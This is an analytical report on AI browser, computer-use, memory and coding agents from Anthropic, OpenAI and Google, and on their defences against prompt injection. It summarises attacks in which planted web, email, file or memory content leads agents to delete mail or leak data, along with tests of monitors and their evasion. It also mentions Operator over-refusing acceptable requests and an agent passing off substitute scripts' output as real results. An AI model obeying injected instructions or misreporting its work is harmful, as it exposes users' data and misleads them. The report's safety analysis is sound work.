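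Developers who used the beta had to provide much of the protection themselves. Anthropic advised them to run Claude on an isolated machine with few privileges, keep login details away from Claude and restrict it to an allowlist of sites. The company built classifiers to detect misuse. With a US election approaching, it also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. It warned customers about prompt injection but did not publish how often such attacks succeeded at launch.

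### The case for releasing it early

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, assigns models to AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer use and kept it at Level 2, which meant the existing safeguards were enough. Anthropic reasoned that computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills.

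Anthropic thought it was probably better to introduce computer use while models were weak than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. Later models might pose catastrophic risks that required Level 3 or 4 safeguards, and computer use could make those risks worse. Introducing it early would let Anthropic start on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high". Jacob Hilton had defended WebGPT on similar grounds.

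The main weakness of this argument for offering computer use is that it includes no condition for stopping. Once customers have built products around computer use, a developer has a commercial reason to offer it with every stronger model, even if the safety problems remain unsolved. Oliver Habryka had raised a related objection to WebGPT, worrying less about that model than about where the research was heading. Anthropic did not say what attack rate would lead it to withhold computer use from a Level 3 model.

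In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports a test of computer use with about 600 prompt injection scenarios, set in web browsers, coding platforms and email. Opus 4 resisted 71 per cent of the attacks without extra safeguards and 89 per cent with them. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and weaker model, did about as well, at 74 and 88 per cent. Anthropic offered computer use with Opus 4 although about one in nine attacks still worked with every defence on.

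Anthropic's later results are much better, and it has trained newer models partly on attacks found by monitoring real use. This partly supports the idea that early release helps developers learn. But the company also collected attacks from automated systems and paid testers, which it could have done without a public beta. The argument also concerns catastrophic risk, and even a weak model can harm individual users, for example by deleting their emails.

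### Operator and its layers of defence

OpenAI released a preview of Operator to a small group of users on 23 January 2025. The agent could order groceries, book tables and buy tickets in a browser. It combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with further training in using a computer. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) divides the dangers into harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model and attacks on the model by websites.

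OpenAI rated tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo that harm. Operator could shop, since buying the wrong shoes is only a nuisance, but it had to ask the user before paying. It had to refuse to trade shares because the risk was too high.

For harmful requests, OpenAI relied on refusals, blocked websites and reviews of how people used the product. Operator refused 97 per cent of the tasks in a test that covered illicit activities and purchases. This caution also made it worse at handling acceptable requests that a model might wrongly refuse. On OpenAI's standard test of such requests, Operator responded properly to only 55 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o.

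OpenAI measured ordinary mistakes by giving the model 100 typical tasks with no safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. In the other five, which were harder to undo or potentially serious, the model sent an email to the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, twice removed labels from batches of emails, and put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.

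As the main defence against such errors, Operator was supposed to ask the user for confirmation before completing an action that changed something in the world, such as sending an email. OpenAI tested this on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, and the model asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent, but did not explain the calculation. If the estimate comes from the 92 per cent figure, it depends on users noticing nearly every error they are shown, and someone who sees "Should I send it?" may well approve without checking the address.

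Operator also refused some legitimate tasks, including bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, because a mistake would be too harmful. It recognised 94 per cent of such tasks in a set of artificial examples. On email and other sensitive sites, OpenAI added "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. This forced people to stay at the screen, but the feature could not detect whether they were following what happened. OpenAI gave no test results for watch mode.

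### Testing Operator against prompt injection

OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. With no defences, the model failed in 62 per cent of them. Written instructions to be careful reduced this to 47 per cent, and the final model, which OpenAI had made more resistant, failed in 23 per cent. The company reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning.

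A separate model, the prompt injection monitor, watched the screen and paused Operator when it detected a possible attack. OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, and it missed one, which had not worked on Operator. It also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Real attacks are rare too. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for each real one and might learn to dismiss the warnings.

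During one red-teaming session, testers found new attacks that lowered the monitor's detection rate to 79 per cent. OpenAI raised it to 99 per cent within a day. The quick repair is encouraging, but 79 per cent is probably a better guide to how the monitor would perform against new attacks. Both of OpenAI's test sets consisted of known attacks, and neither measures how the monitor would perform against an attacker who studied the defences and revised the attack until it worked.

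OpenAI's red teamers had more freedom to experiment. Staff first tested a version with no safeguards, with orders to step in before it did real damage. Outside testers in 20 countries then tried to get around the first safeguards. OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm, so the testers sometimes used mock websites and emails. The company acknowledged that the testers' findings might not capture the worst that could happen on the live web.

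At the launch, Willison doubted that the defences would hold once more people began to attack them. He advised users to start a new session for every task, so that Operator would not still be logged in to sites from the last one. In February 2025 he described a successful attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Operator followed instructions Rehberger had planted, opened a site where the user was logged in, and leaked the user's private email address. The attack worked partly because Operator kept people logged in between sessions by default.

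### What Operator could not yet do

OpenAI's safety framework allowed it to release only models it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards. The company thought browser control might matter for two of the risks the framework covers, biological weapons and a model's ability to survive on its own. It adapted a test for each and rated Operator "low" on both.

In the biology test, Operator succeeded 1 per cent of the time overall, although it reached the upload page of a DNA supplier in all ten attempts at that task. It failed mostly because it misread long strings of letters on the screen. In the autonomy test, it reached the final payment step for renting a powerful computer in 60 per cent of attempts. It never found a password-like key stored in a file, a task that GPT-4o completed 32 per cent of the time using text commands. Operator tended to read such keys off the screen instead of copying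 and pasting them, and it made errors when it edited code the same way.

These results support the "low" rating for Operator as OpenAI released it. They are weaker evidence about the underlying model, because its worst failures came from having to do everything by sight, and Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, also had a text terminal.

On 11 March 2025 OpenAI offered the same model to selected programmers, who could use it outside a browser. OpenAI warned that they could rewrite the model's instructions in ways that weakened its refusals, that a prompt injection could do more damage on a user's own computer, and that people could commit fraud or send spam on a larger scale. The model scored 38.1 per cent on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, so OpenAI recommended human oversight. OpenAI kept its checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, and supplied a ready-made container that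 programmers could choose to use. It also kept the main layers of defence when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic put Claude into its customers' own browsers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an extension for 1,000 subscribers to Max, Anthropic's premium plan, chosen from a waitlist. The company wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical. It argued that internal tests could not reproduce the variety of real browsing. It also called AI that uses browsers "inevitable" and noted that competing agents were already appearing, which suggests competition influenced the timing.

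Users chose which sites Claude could visit, and by default it asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could also turn on an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked much less often.

Anthropic ran all its safety tests in autonomous mode. Across 123 test cases built from 29 attack scenarios, 23.6 per cent of attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2 per cent succeeded with them. In one attack that succeeded without the defences, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked Claude to delete messages as "mailbox hygiene", and Claude did so without checking. Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that work only in browsers, such as those using form fields that people cannot see. The defences reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7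 per cent to zero.

Willison (2025) called the 11.2 per cent attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. The figure probably overstates the danger to someone who reads every confirmation, and it is a rate per deliberate attack, not per page visited. Even so, a criminal can put the same malicious text in front of thousands of people, so an attack that works one time in nine could still harm many of them.

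The small pilot was a sensible response to this result because it limited how many people an attack could reach. Anthropic said it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but did not name a threshold.

### Attackers who try again

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, alongside the release of Claude Opus 4.5. It based the decision on a harder kind of test, in which an automated attacker tried and combined techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0 per cent succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 per cent succeeded with the improved safeguards. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 13.8 to 2.0 per cent.

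Anthropic trained Opus 4.5 on simulated web pages that contained prompt injections, and rewarded it for refusing to follow them. It also improved the classifiers that scan what the model reads and the warnings the model receives when those classifiers flag a possible injection.

In the same test, the August defences did little against a persistent attacker. They had halved the attack success rate on the 123 fixed cases, but here they reduced it only from 13.8 to 10.7 per cent for Sonnet 4 and from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and considered even a 1 per cent rate a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

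Tests on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed how much repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success. According to SuperAlign, which summarised Anthropic's figures, a single attack on the model as it operated a desktop succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the attacker's success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted programming environment, the same attacker had no success in 200 attempts. An agent with only a few text-based tools gives an attacker far fewer ways to attack than one that can click on anything.

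PromptArmor, a security company, got around the defences in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, using a malicious file in a folder the user had shared with it. VentureBeat reported that Claude sent private data out of its sandbox through one of Anthropic's own services, which was on the allowlist. Willison objected to Cowork's advice that users watch for suspicious actions because he thought it unfair to expect this of non-programmers.

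### Low attack rates and wider release in 2026

The success rate of prompt injection attacks fell sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected organisations. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that a single attack succeeded about 0.4 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer without safeguards. In the browser test, one attack in 148 worked. Models on general sale then improved too. Anthropic reported a success rate below 0.08 per cent for attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in its browser extension, and no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

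A model that resists every attack in a test of this size may still be vulnerable. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it would meet, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The true rate could be higher, because real attackers don't choose at random from Anthropic's scenarios.

Later in 2026 Anthropic released the extension to customers on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier now approves or blocks each action by default, based on a comparison with the user's original request. In the 2025 pilot, autonomy was an experimental option.

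Anthropic retired its original test because none of the attacks in it succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. It replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red teamers. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4, it gives the share of attacks that the model failed to resist.

| Test | Attacks used | Success rate before added defences | Success rate with them |
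|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions | 62% | 23%, before the monitor |
| Claude Opus 4, computer use, May 2025 | About 600 scenarios | 29% | 11% |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome, November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Chrome, 2026 test | Attacks from professional red teamers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with 2025 safeguards |
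| Claude Opus 5 in Chrome, 2026 test | Attacks from professional red teamers | 3.8% | 0% |

With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 had an attack rate of 1.4 per cent in the first test and 16.7 per cent in the second. Anthropic changed some other conditions between the two, including how long the model could reason, but the second test's stronger attacks probably explain most of the gap. The lower figure, published with the November release, therefore partly reflected which attacks Anthropic knew about at the time. Its figures for Opus 5 may prove just as optimistic once testers have had another year to find stronger attacks.

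The improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 is still real, because both faced the same stronger test. Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, did slightly worse than Opus 5, with 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeding despite the safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all involved low-severity scenarios.

Outside tests have also found newer models more resistant to prompt injection. The Decoder reported that, on a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind. Anthropic has also used a live bug bounty to pay outsiders for finding attacks that work.

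Anthropic's rates for the extension count only attacks that reached the model, and its figures do not show how often the new classifier blocks an action the user wanted or allows a mistake that no attacker caused, such as an email to the wrong person. OpenAI measured such mistakes for Operator, but on only 100 tasks. The success rates also count all attacks equally, although a leaked password matters more than an unwanted click.

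### Google's browser agents

Google started with a narrower design. In December 2024 it gave trusted testers Project Mariner, a research prototype that worked through a Chrome extension. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. In May 2025 Google moved it to browsers on cloud computers, where it could work on up to ten tasks at once. This made Mariner more useful, but people could no longer follow everything it did. Google offered this version to US subscribers on its most expensive plan.

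In October 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use to developers as a public preview. A separate safety service assessed each action the model proposed, and developers could require the user to confirm high-stakes ones. Google had designed the model mainly for browsers and had not yet optimised it to control a whole desktop.

Google then built agent features into Chrome itself. In December 2025 it described a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each proposed action and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker cannot reach it directly with text on the page. Chrome also restricts the agent to sites related to the task and lets it only read some of them. The user must approve visits to banking and medical sites, logins with saved passwords, purchases and messages. In January 2026 Google released the feature, called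 auto browse, to paying subscribers in the United States.

Unlike training a model to resist injections, restricting the sites it can use can still work after an attack has fooled the model. The restriction helps less when the attack comes from a site the task requires, such as a malicious message in an inbox the user has asked the agent to sort. Google gave no attack success rates when it described this design, which makes it hard to compare with Anthropic's. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, in which Gemini models were the most vulnerable of 14 models. Attackers with 100 attempts succeeded up to 75.6 per cent of the time against them, and 4.8 per cent against Mythos Preview. The benchmark tests models, not Chrome, so it does not show how many of those attacks the critic and the site restrictions would have stopped.

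## ChatGPT agent and persistent memory: joining some tools and holding one back

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Operator's replacement, which combined browser control with several tools the company had offered separately. OpenAI withheld persistent memory, which ordinary ChatGPT already had, because it worried that a hidden instruction on a web page could get the agent to give away what ChatGPT had stored about the user.

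### The tools OpenAI joined

According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the agent had a visual browser like Operator's, a simpler text browser for reading, a terminal for running commands and programs, and connectors to accounts such as Gmail and GitHub. These tools shared one virtual computer, so the model could download a file from a website, edit it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

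The connectors let the agent read a user's email or calendar. The user had to take over the agent's browser and log in before it could act on those sites. OpenAI did not record what the user typed, but the browser kept cookies (the small files that websites use to recognise a returning visitor), so the agent's browser could stay logged in after the task ended.

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example of how combining these tools could harm a user. A user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While searching the web, the agent reads a malicious comment that tells it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. The attack requires both the browser, through which the agent reads the comment, and access to Gmail, where it finds the code.

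OpenAI put especially tight network limits on the terminal. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that programs there could send only GET requests, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. This closed off a fast and nearly invisible way to send data out. The visual browser could still submit forms, but the agent was supposed to ask before taking consequential actions there, and the user could watch.

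OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's wider tools and larger audience raised its overall risk, even with the new safeguards. Operator had started with a small group of users. ChatGPT agent went to Pro subscribers on launch day, 17 July, and to Plus and Team subscribers over the next few days. It reached the Enterprise and Edu plans on 8 August, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025).

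### Tests against prompt injection

OpenAI tested how often the model resisted malicious or irrelevant instructions on web pages. It compared the agent with both versions of Operator.

| What the model had to do | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore stray instructions or attempts to extract data, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Ignore stray instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
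| Avoid leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoid fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring stray instructions, but slightly worse than the o3 version at protecting private data (78 per cent against 80). OpenAI gave no sample sizes, so that difference may be due to chance. In the hardest test, one attack in three succeeded. These results cover the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmations around it. OpenAI published no success rate for attacks on the complete system, which matters because these other layers had to stop the attacks that the model missed.

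The agent asked for confirmation in 91 per cent of the cases where it should have. For the most serious actions the rate was higher, at 100 per cent for financial transactions and for changes to who could open a file, and 99.9 per cent for high-stakes messages. It also passed all eight manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. But it refused only 89 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, while Operator on o3 refused 98 per cent.

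Several cybersecurity organisations also tried to extract data through prompt injection before the launch. OpenAI used their findings to improve its defences. It withheld the details to avoid giving attackers a guide, and did not say how many attacks the organisations found. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the agent for conventional security flaws and weaknesses specific to AI, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025).

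### Why OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. It applied the High safeguards anyway, on the recommendation of its internal Safety Advisory Group, because earlier models were close to the threshold and several small improvements could add up to cross it.

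The agent's tools accounted for some of the improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version without the usual refusals. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks where searching helped little, and better where it had to gather and analyse many sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio concluded that this skill gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

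Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a similar version. They found its answers close to a specialist's, but it was less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. Some of its errors could have set a person with some experience back by months. In one SecureBio task, the agent failed to install a biological design program, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results.

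OpenAI also tested whether the finished product helped novices, using contractors with scientific backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, each about making a different biological agent, using ChatGPT agent for one and search engines but no language model for the other. Average scores were 50.5 per cent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 per cent without it on one topic, and 36.9 and 37.8 per cent on the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the result does not rule out a modest one. The safeguards were also on, so the study provides little evidence of what someone who got around them could achieve.

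In cybersecurity, the agent performed about as well as o3 and stayed below the High threshold. OpenAI relied on results from tests run without browsing, so that the model could not look up published solutions. This was a sound way to measure the model's hacking skill, but it did not show how much an attacker would gain from using the browser and terminal together.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and added two automated checks to all the agent's traffic, including the results of its tool calls. The first check flagged 96 per cent of biology content. The second, a reasoning model, assessed whether that content was dangerous. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 84 per cent of dangerous material, and about a third of its warnings were false alarms. OpenAI could also ban users who kept trying to obtain such material.

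Outside testers then looked for ways around these defences, and OpenAI changed the product in response:

- Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was acceptable.
- The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, meaning methods that work across many harmful requests. OpenAI had shown it the monitors' reasoning and the policy text, which an ordinary attacker would not have. It patched all seven.
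- FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

OpenAI gave better evidence here than it did for plugins in 2023, because it named the testers, counted the serious findings and reported what happened to those findings. But it had yet to send the UK institute the updated system for further testing, so the card does not show whether the institute could have broken the final version too.

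### Why memory stayed off

OpenAI said it would disable ChatGPT agent's memory at launch to reduce the risk that prompt injections would extract data from it, and that it might revisit the decision later.

The risk comes from how ChatGPT uses memory. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who had attacked Operator, explained in his blog post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025) that ChatGPT's saved memories sit in its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Everything in memory is therefore already in the conversation when the model opens a malicious page. The agent had leaked such data in 22 per cent of OpenAI's tests. It could also visit most websites and fill in forms, so an attacker would have many ways to get the data out.

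With memory off, even a successful attack could not make the agent leak stored memories. A connected inbox often holds more sensitive material than a list of preferences, but users had to connect it deliberately and could disconnect it for a particular task. Memory, by contrast, was on by default in ChatGPT, and many users probably had only a vague idea of what it contained.

It is unclear when OpenAI reversed the decision. The agent's release notes have only two entries, from July and August 2025, and neither mentions memory. By late 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn the agent and was sending users to ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks.

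ChatGPT Work does use memory. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) reconstructed its design by experimenting with the product from outside OpenAI. ChatGPT maintains a profile of the user in the background and gives it to Work when a task begins. The agent can use the profile but cannot edit it. It also gets a short summary of recent tasks and can search past conversations with a separate tool. Shlok guessed that OpenAI kept these stores off the agent's own computer partly as a safeguard.

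If this reconstruction is right, OpenAI restored read access to memory, which it had worried about in 2025, but continued to withhold direct write access. Withholding write access would make it harder for a malicious page to plant a lasting instruction during a task, but the page could still contain a request for the profile's contents. OpenAI did not discuss this risk or explain what had changed since 2025 in its July release notes for Work.

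In September 2026 OpenAI went further with "dots", agents that keep running between conversations and have their own cloud computers and persistent memory. OpenAI at first limited them to adults on certain expensive plans and left them off by default for Enterprise customers.

In 2025 OpenAI withheld memory from an agent with web access. Lockdown Mode, which it opened to all logged-in users in June 2026, instead lets users give up most web access. It restricts live browsing, agent features and file downloads to reduce the risk of data theft, but only for people who know they need it.

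### How ChatGPT's memory grew

OpenAI released memory in stages over more than two years. The first entries come from *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which OpenAI later updated, and the last two come from its general release notes.

| Date | What changed | Who had access first |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT saved details that users asked it to keep or that it picked up itself | A small share of free and Plus users |
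| September 2024 | ChatGPT began to tell users when it updated a memory | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT drew on all of a user's past conversations | Plus and Pro users |
| June 2025 | A lighter version drew on recent conversations | Free users |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT made more use of past chats, saved files and connected Gmail accounts | Plus and Pro users |
| June 2026 | ChatGPT continually updated its memories without being asked | Plus and Pro users in the United States |

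In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI discussed memory mainly as a privacy issue. It was working to reduce bias and was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. Users could delete memories, turn the feature off or use a temporary chat that neither used nor created memories. OpenAI published no test results with the announcement and did not mention prompt injection.

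The 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory relies on a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, this process combines information from many conversations without being told to remember anything. Longform.social reports that OpenAI judged the new memory partly on whether it carried forward useful context and followed the user's preferences. A system could do well on these measures of usefulness and still be easy to attack.

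The new design also makes memory harder to inspect. The original feature kept a list of separate items that a user could read and delete. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the newer summary may omit things ChatGPT remembers, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. Someone looking for a planted memory would face the same problem. But a memory that ChatGPT keeps revising might drop a planted item that a fixed list would have kept.

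Anthropic released memory for Claude later. Automation Switch reports that it became free on all plans on 2 March 2026, with a tool for importing memories from ChatGPT, and that Claude keeps memory separate for each project. That separation should limit how far a false memory can spread, though an import could introduce one. Outsiders have had to work out some of the design themselves. In September 2025 Willison recommended Shlok's reverse-engineering of Claude's memory as a guide to how it differed from ChatGPT's.

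The version history in Anthropic's memory tool for developers helps a customer recover from an attack, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed. Sharing a memory store among several agents adds the risk that they will use it as an unplanned message board, as agents in an OpenAI research sandbox did in 2026.

### Attacks that persist through memory

An ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but an instruction saved to memory can outlast it. Rehberger showed this within three months of the memory rollout. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how an attacker can reach memory through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier, 2024) summarises a demonstration in which ChatGPT stored false memories that its user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and thought the Earth was flat,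 then used them in later conversations.

Rehberger made these memories absurd so that anyone could see the attack had worked. His next demonstration, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, was more serious. An instruction on a website planted a memory that made ChatGPT send the user's messages and its own replies to an outside server. Because the instruction was in memory, the leak continued in new chats.

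OpenAI blocked the route used to send the data out. But Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a news report in which Rehberger warned that untrusted content remained a problem. In May 2025, Rehberger confirmed that an attacker could still make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent. The notices OpenAI added in September 2024 gave users a chance to spot this, but OpenAI attributed them to feedback from its early memory test and did not mention the attack.

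Extending memory to past chats gave attackers more to steal. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how Rehberger got around a check on links and extracted information about a user's earlier conversations. The attack read what ChatGPT had already put in the model's context, so it didn't have to plant anything first. OpenAI cited this danger when it turned memory off for the agent.

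Other researchers found similar weaknesses. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company Tenable had discovered a set of attacks, one of which hid instructions in content so that ChatGPT would save them. Tenable described ChatGPT as extremely susceptible to prompt injection while browsing. LayerX, another security company, studied Atlas, a ChatGPT web browser that OpenAI retired in August 2026. NHIMG explains that a memory planted there could follow a user from a home computer to a work one because it belonged to the account, not the device, so cleaning or replacing the computer would not have removed it.

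In early 2026 the security company Radware published an attack it called ZombieAgent. Radware put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file with ChatGPT, it saved the instructions to memory. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. In the demonstration, that task was to leak sensitive data.

OpenAI again responded by blocking a route for stolen data to leave. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news report, describes a rule that ChatGPT may not open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it. Such fixes are valuable against data theft, but they do less against a planted memory that causes harm without sending data out, such as one that makes ChatGPT recommend a fraudulent supplier or give bad medical advice. The 2026 memory sources may also have given attackers another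 way to reach ChatGPT, because anyone can email a connected Gmail account. It is not publicly known how well OpenAI filters such messages before ChatGPT uses them for personalisation.

### Whether developers test memory as closely as browsing

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about attacks through memory. The ChatGPT agent card gives four resistance rates for attacks through a browser and none for memory, which is reasonable because memory was off. But OpenAI's announcements about memory from 2024 to 2026 give no attack rates either. Anthropic did not list memory among the settings for its prompt injection test of Claude Opus 4.

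OpenAI has expanded its testing of other kinds of injection. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that automated attacks on Atlas led the company to issue a security update. In August 2026 OpenAI added results to GPT-5.6's system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), one version failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks sent directly in chat, but failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Planted memories usually arrive through tools and outside content too, so the 0.05 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often they would succeed.

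Most of the public evidence on memory attacks comes from outside researchers, though OpenAI may have tested them privately. The researchers show that an attack is possible but rarely report how often it works. To measure that, a developer would need to record how often hostile content gets into memory, how long it stays there and how often it changes what the model does later.

A test limited to one session could badly underestimate the danger. Suppose an attack plants an instruction in memory 1 per cent of the time, and the instruction then causes harm in one session out of ten. If sessions are independent, the chance of harm at least once in 30 sessions is about 96 per cent for a user with the planted instruction. For each user the attacker targets, it is nearly 1 per cent, but testing only the first session after the attack would give a figure of 0.1 per cent.

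## Codex and Claude Code: internet switches and approval prompts

A coding agent edits the files of a software project and runs commands to test the result. OpenAI at first kept its coding agent, Codex, off the internet while it worked, and Anthropic had its agent, Claude Code, ask the user before each action that could change something. By 2026 each company had adopted much of the other's approach, and both had begun to hand approvals to a second AI model.

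### Codex and its internet switch

When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, the agent ran in a container in OpenAI's cloud and had no internet access while it worked. On 3 June OpenAI added a setting that let users turn access on. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that a setup script with full internet access first installs the software the project needs, and then the agent takes over, offline by default. OpenAI says it removes the setup's passwords and other secrets before the agent starts, so a prompt injection cannot steal them.

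A user who turns on internet access chooses one of three allowlists. The first is empty, for users who want to name every site themselves. The second contains about 70 domains that programmers commonly use to download software, and the third allows every domain. The user can also limit the agent to GET requests and two similar types.

OpenAI named four risks of internet access: prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, downloads that contain malware or security flaws, and code whose licence restricts its use. In its example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described on GitHub. The bug report tells the agent to run a command that supposedly triggers the error but actually sends details of the user's latest change to a stranger's server. The limit on request types would stop this command, which uses a POST request, though an attacker can also hide data in the address of a GET request. Willison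 thought it sensible to keep the internet off by default and offer an allowlist.

An allowlist protects less than it appears to, because an allowed domain can offer many services besides downloads. OpenAI's ready-made list includes two such domains, github.com and google.com. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that the list leaves several ways to send data out, and that researchers have demonstrated attacks that still work. Anthropic encountered the same problem in the attack on Claude Cowork. Its *How we contain Claude across products* argues that a developer who allows a domain gives the agent access to every function available there. By allowing its own service, Anthropic had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, so it added a check that rejects requests made with a key belonging to anyone but the user.

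Codex can also run on a user's computer, where the operating system enforces a sandbox. By default, OpenAI lets the agent edit files in the project folder but gives its commands no network access. The agent must ask the user before it does anything outside those limits. Its web searches use OpenAI's saved pages. Users can remove the sandbox and the approval prompts with a setting that OpenAI labels "dangerous" and advises against.

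OpenAI kept these defaults through at least the late summer of 2026. At the end of August, Vaughan's (2026) *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* listed a blocked network and approval on request as the defaults for local use. In a September copy of OpenAI's Chinese-language cloud guide, *智能体互联网访问*, the agent's internet access was still off by default. OpenAI chose cautious defaults but let each user or, in a company, an administrator decide whether to widen access.

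### Claude Code: from prompts to a sandbox

Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, and at first it relied mainly on the user's approval for safety. It could read files freely but had to ask before it edited a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were programmers who could judge a command. Within weeks, Anthropic saw that people paid less attention to each prompt as they received more of them, which it calls approval fatigue.

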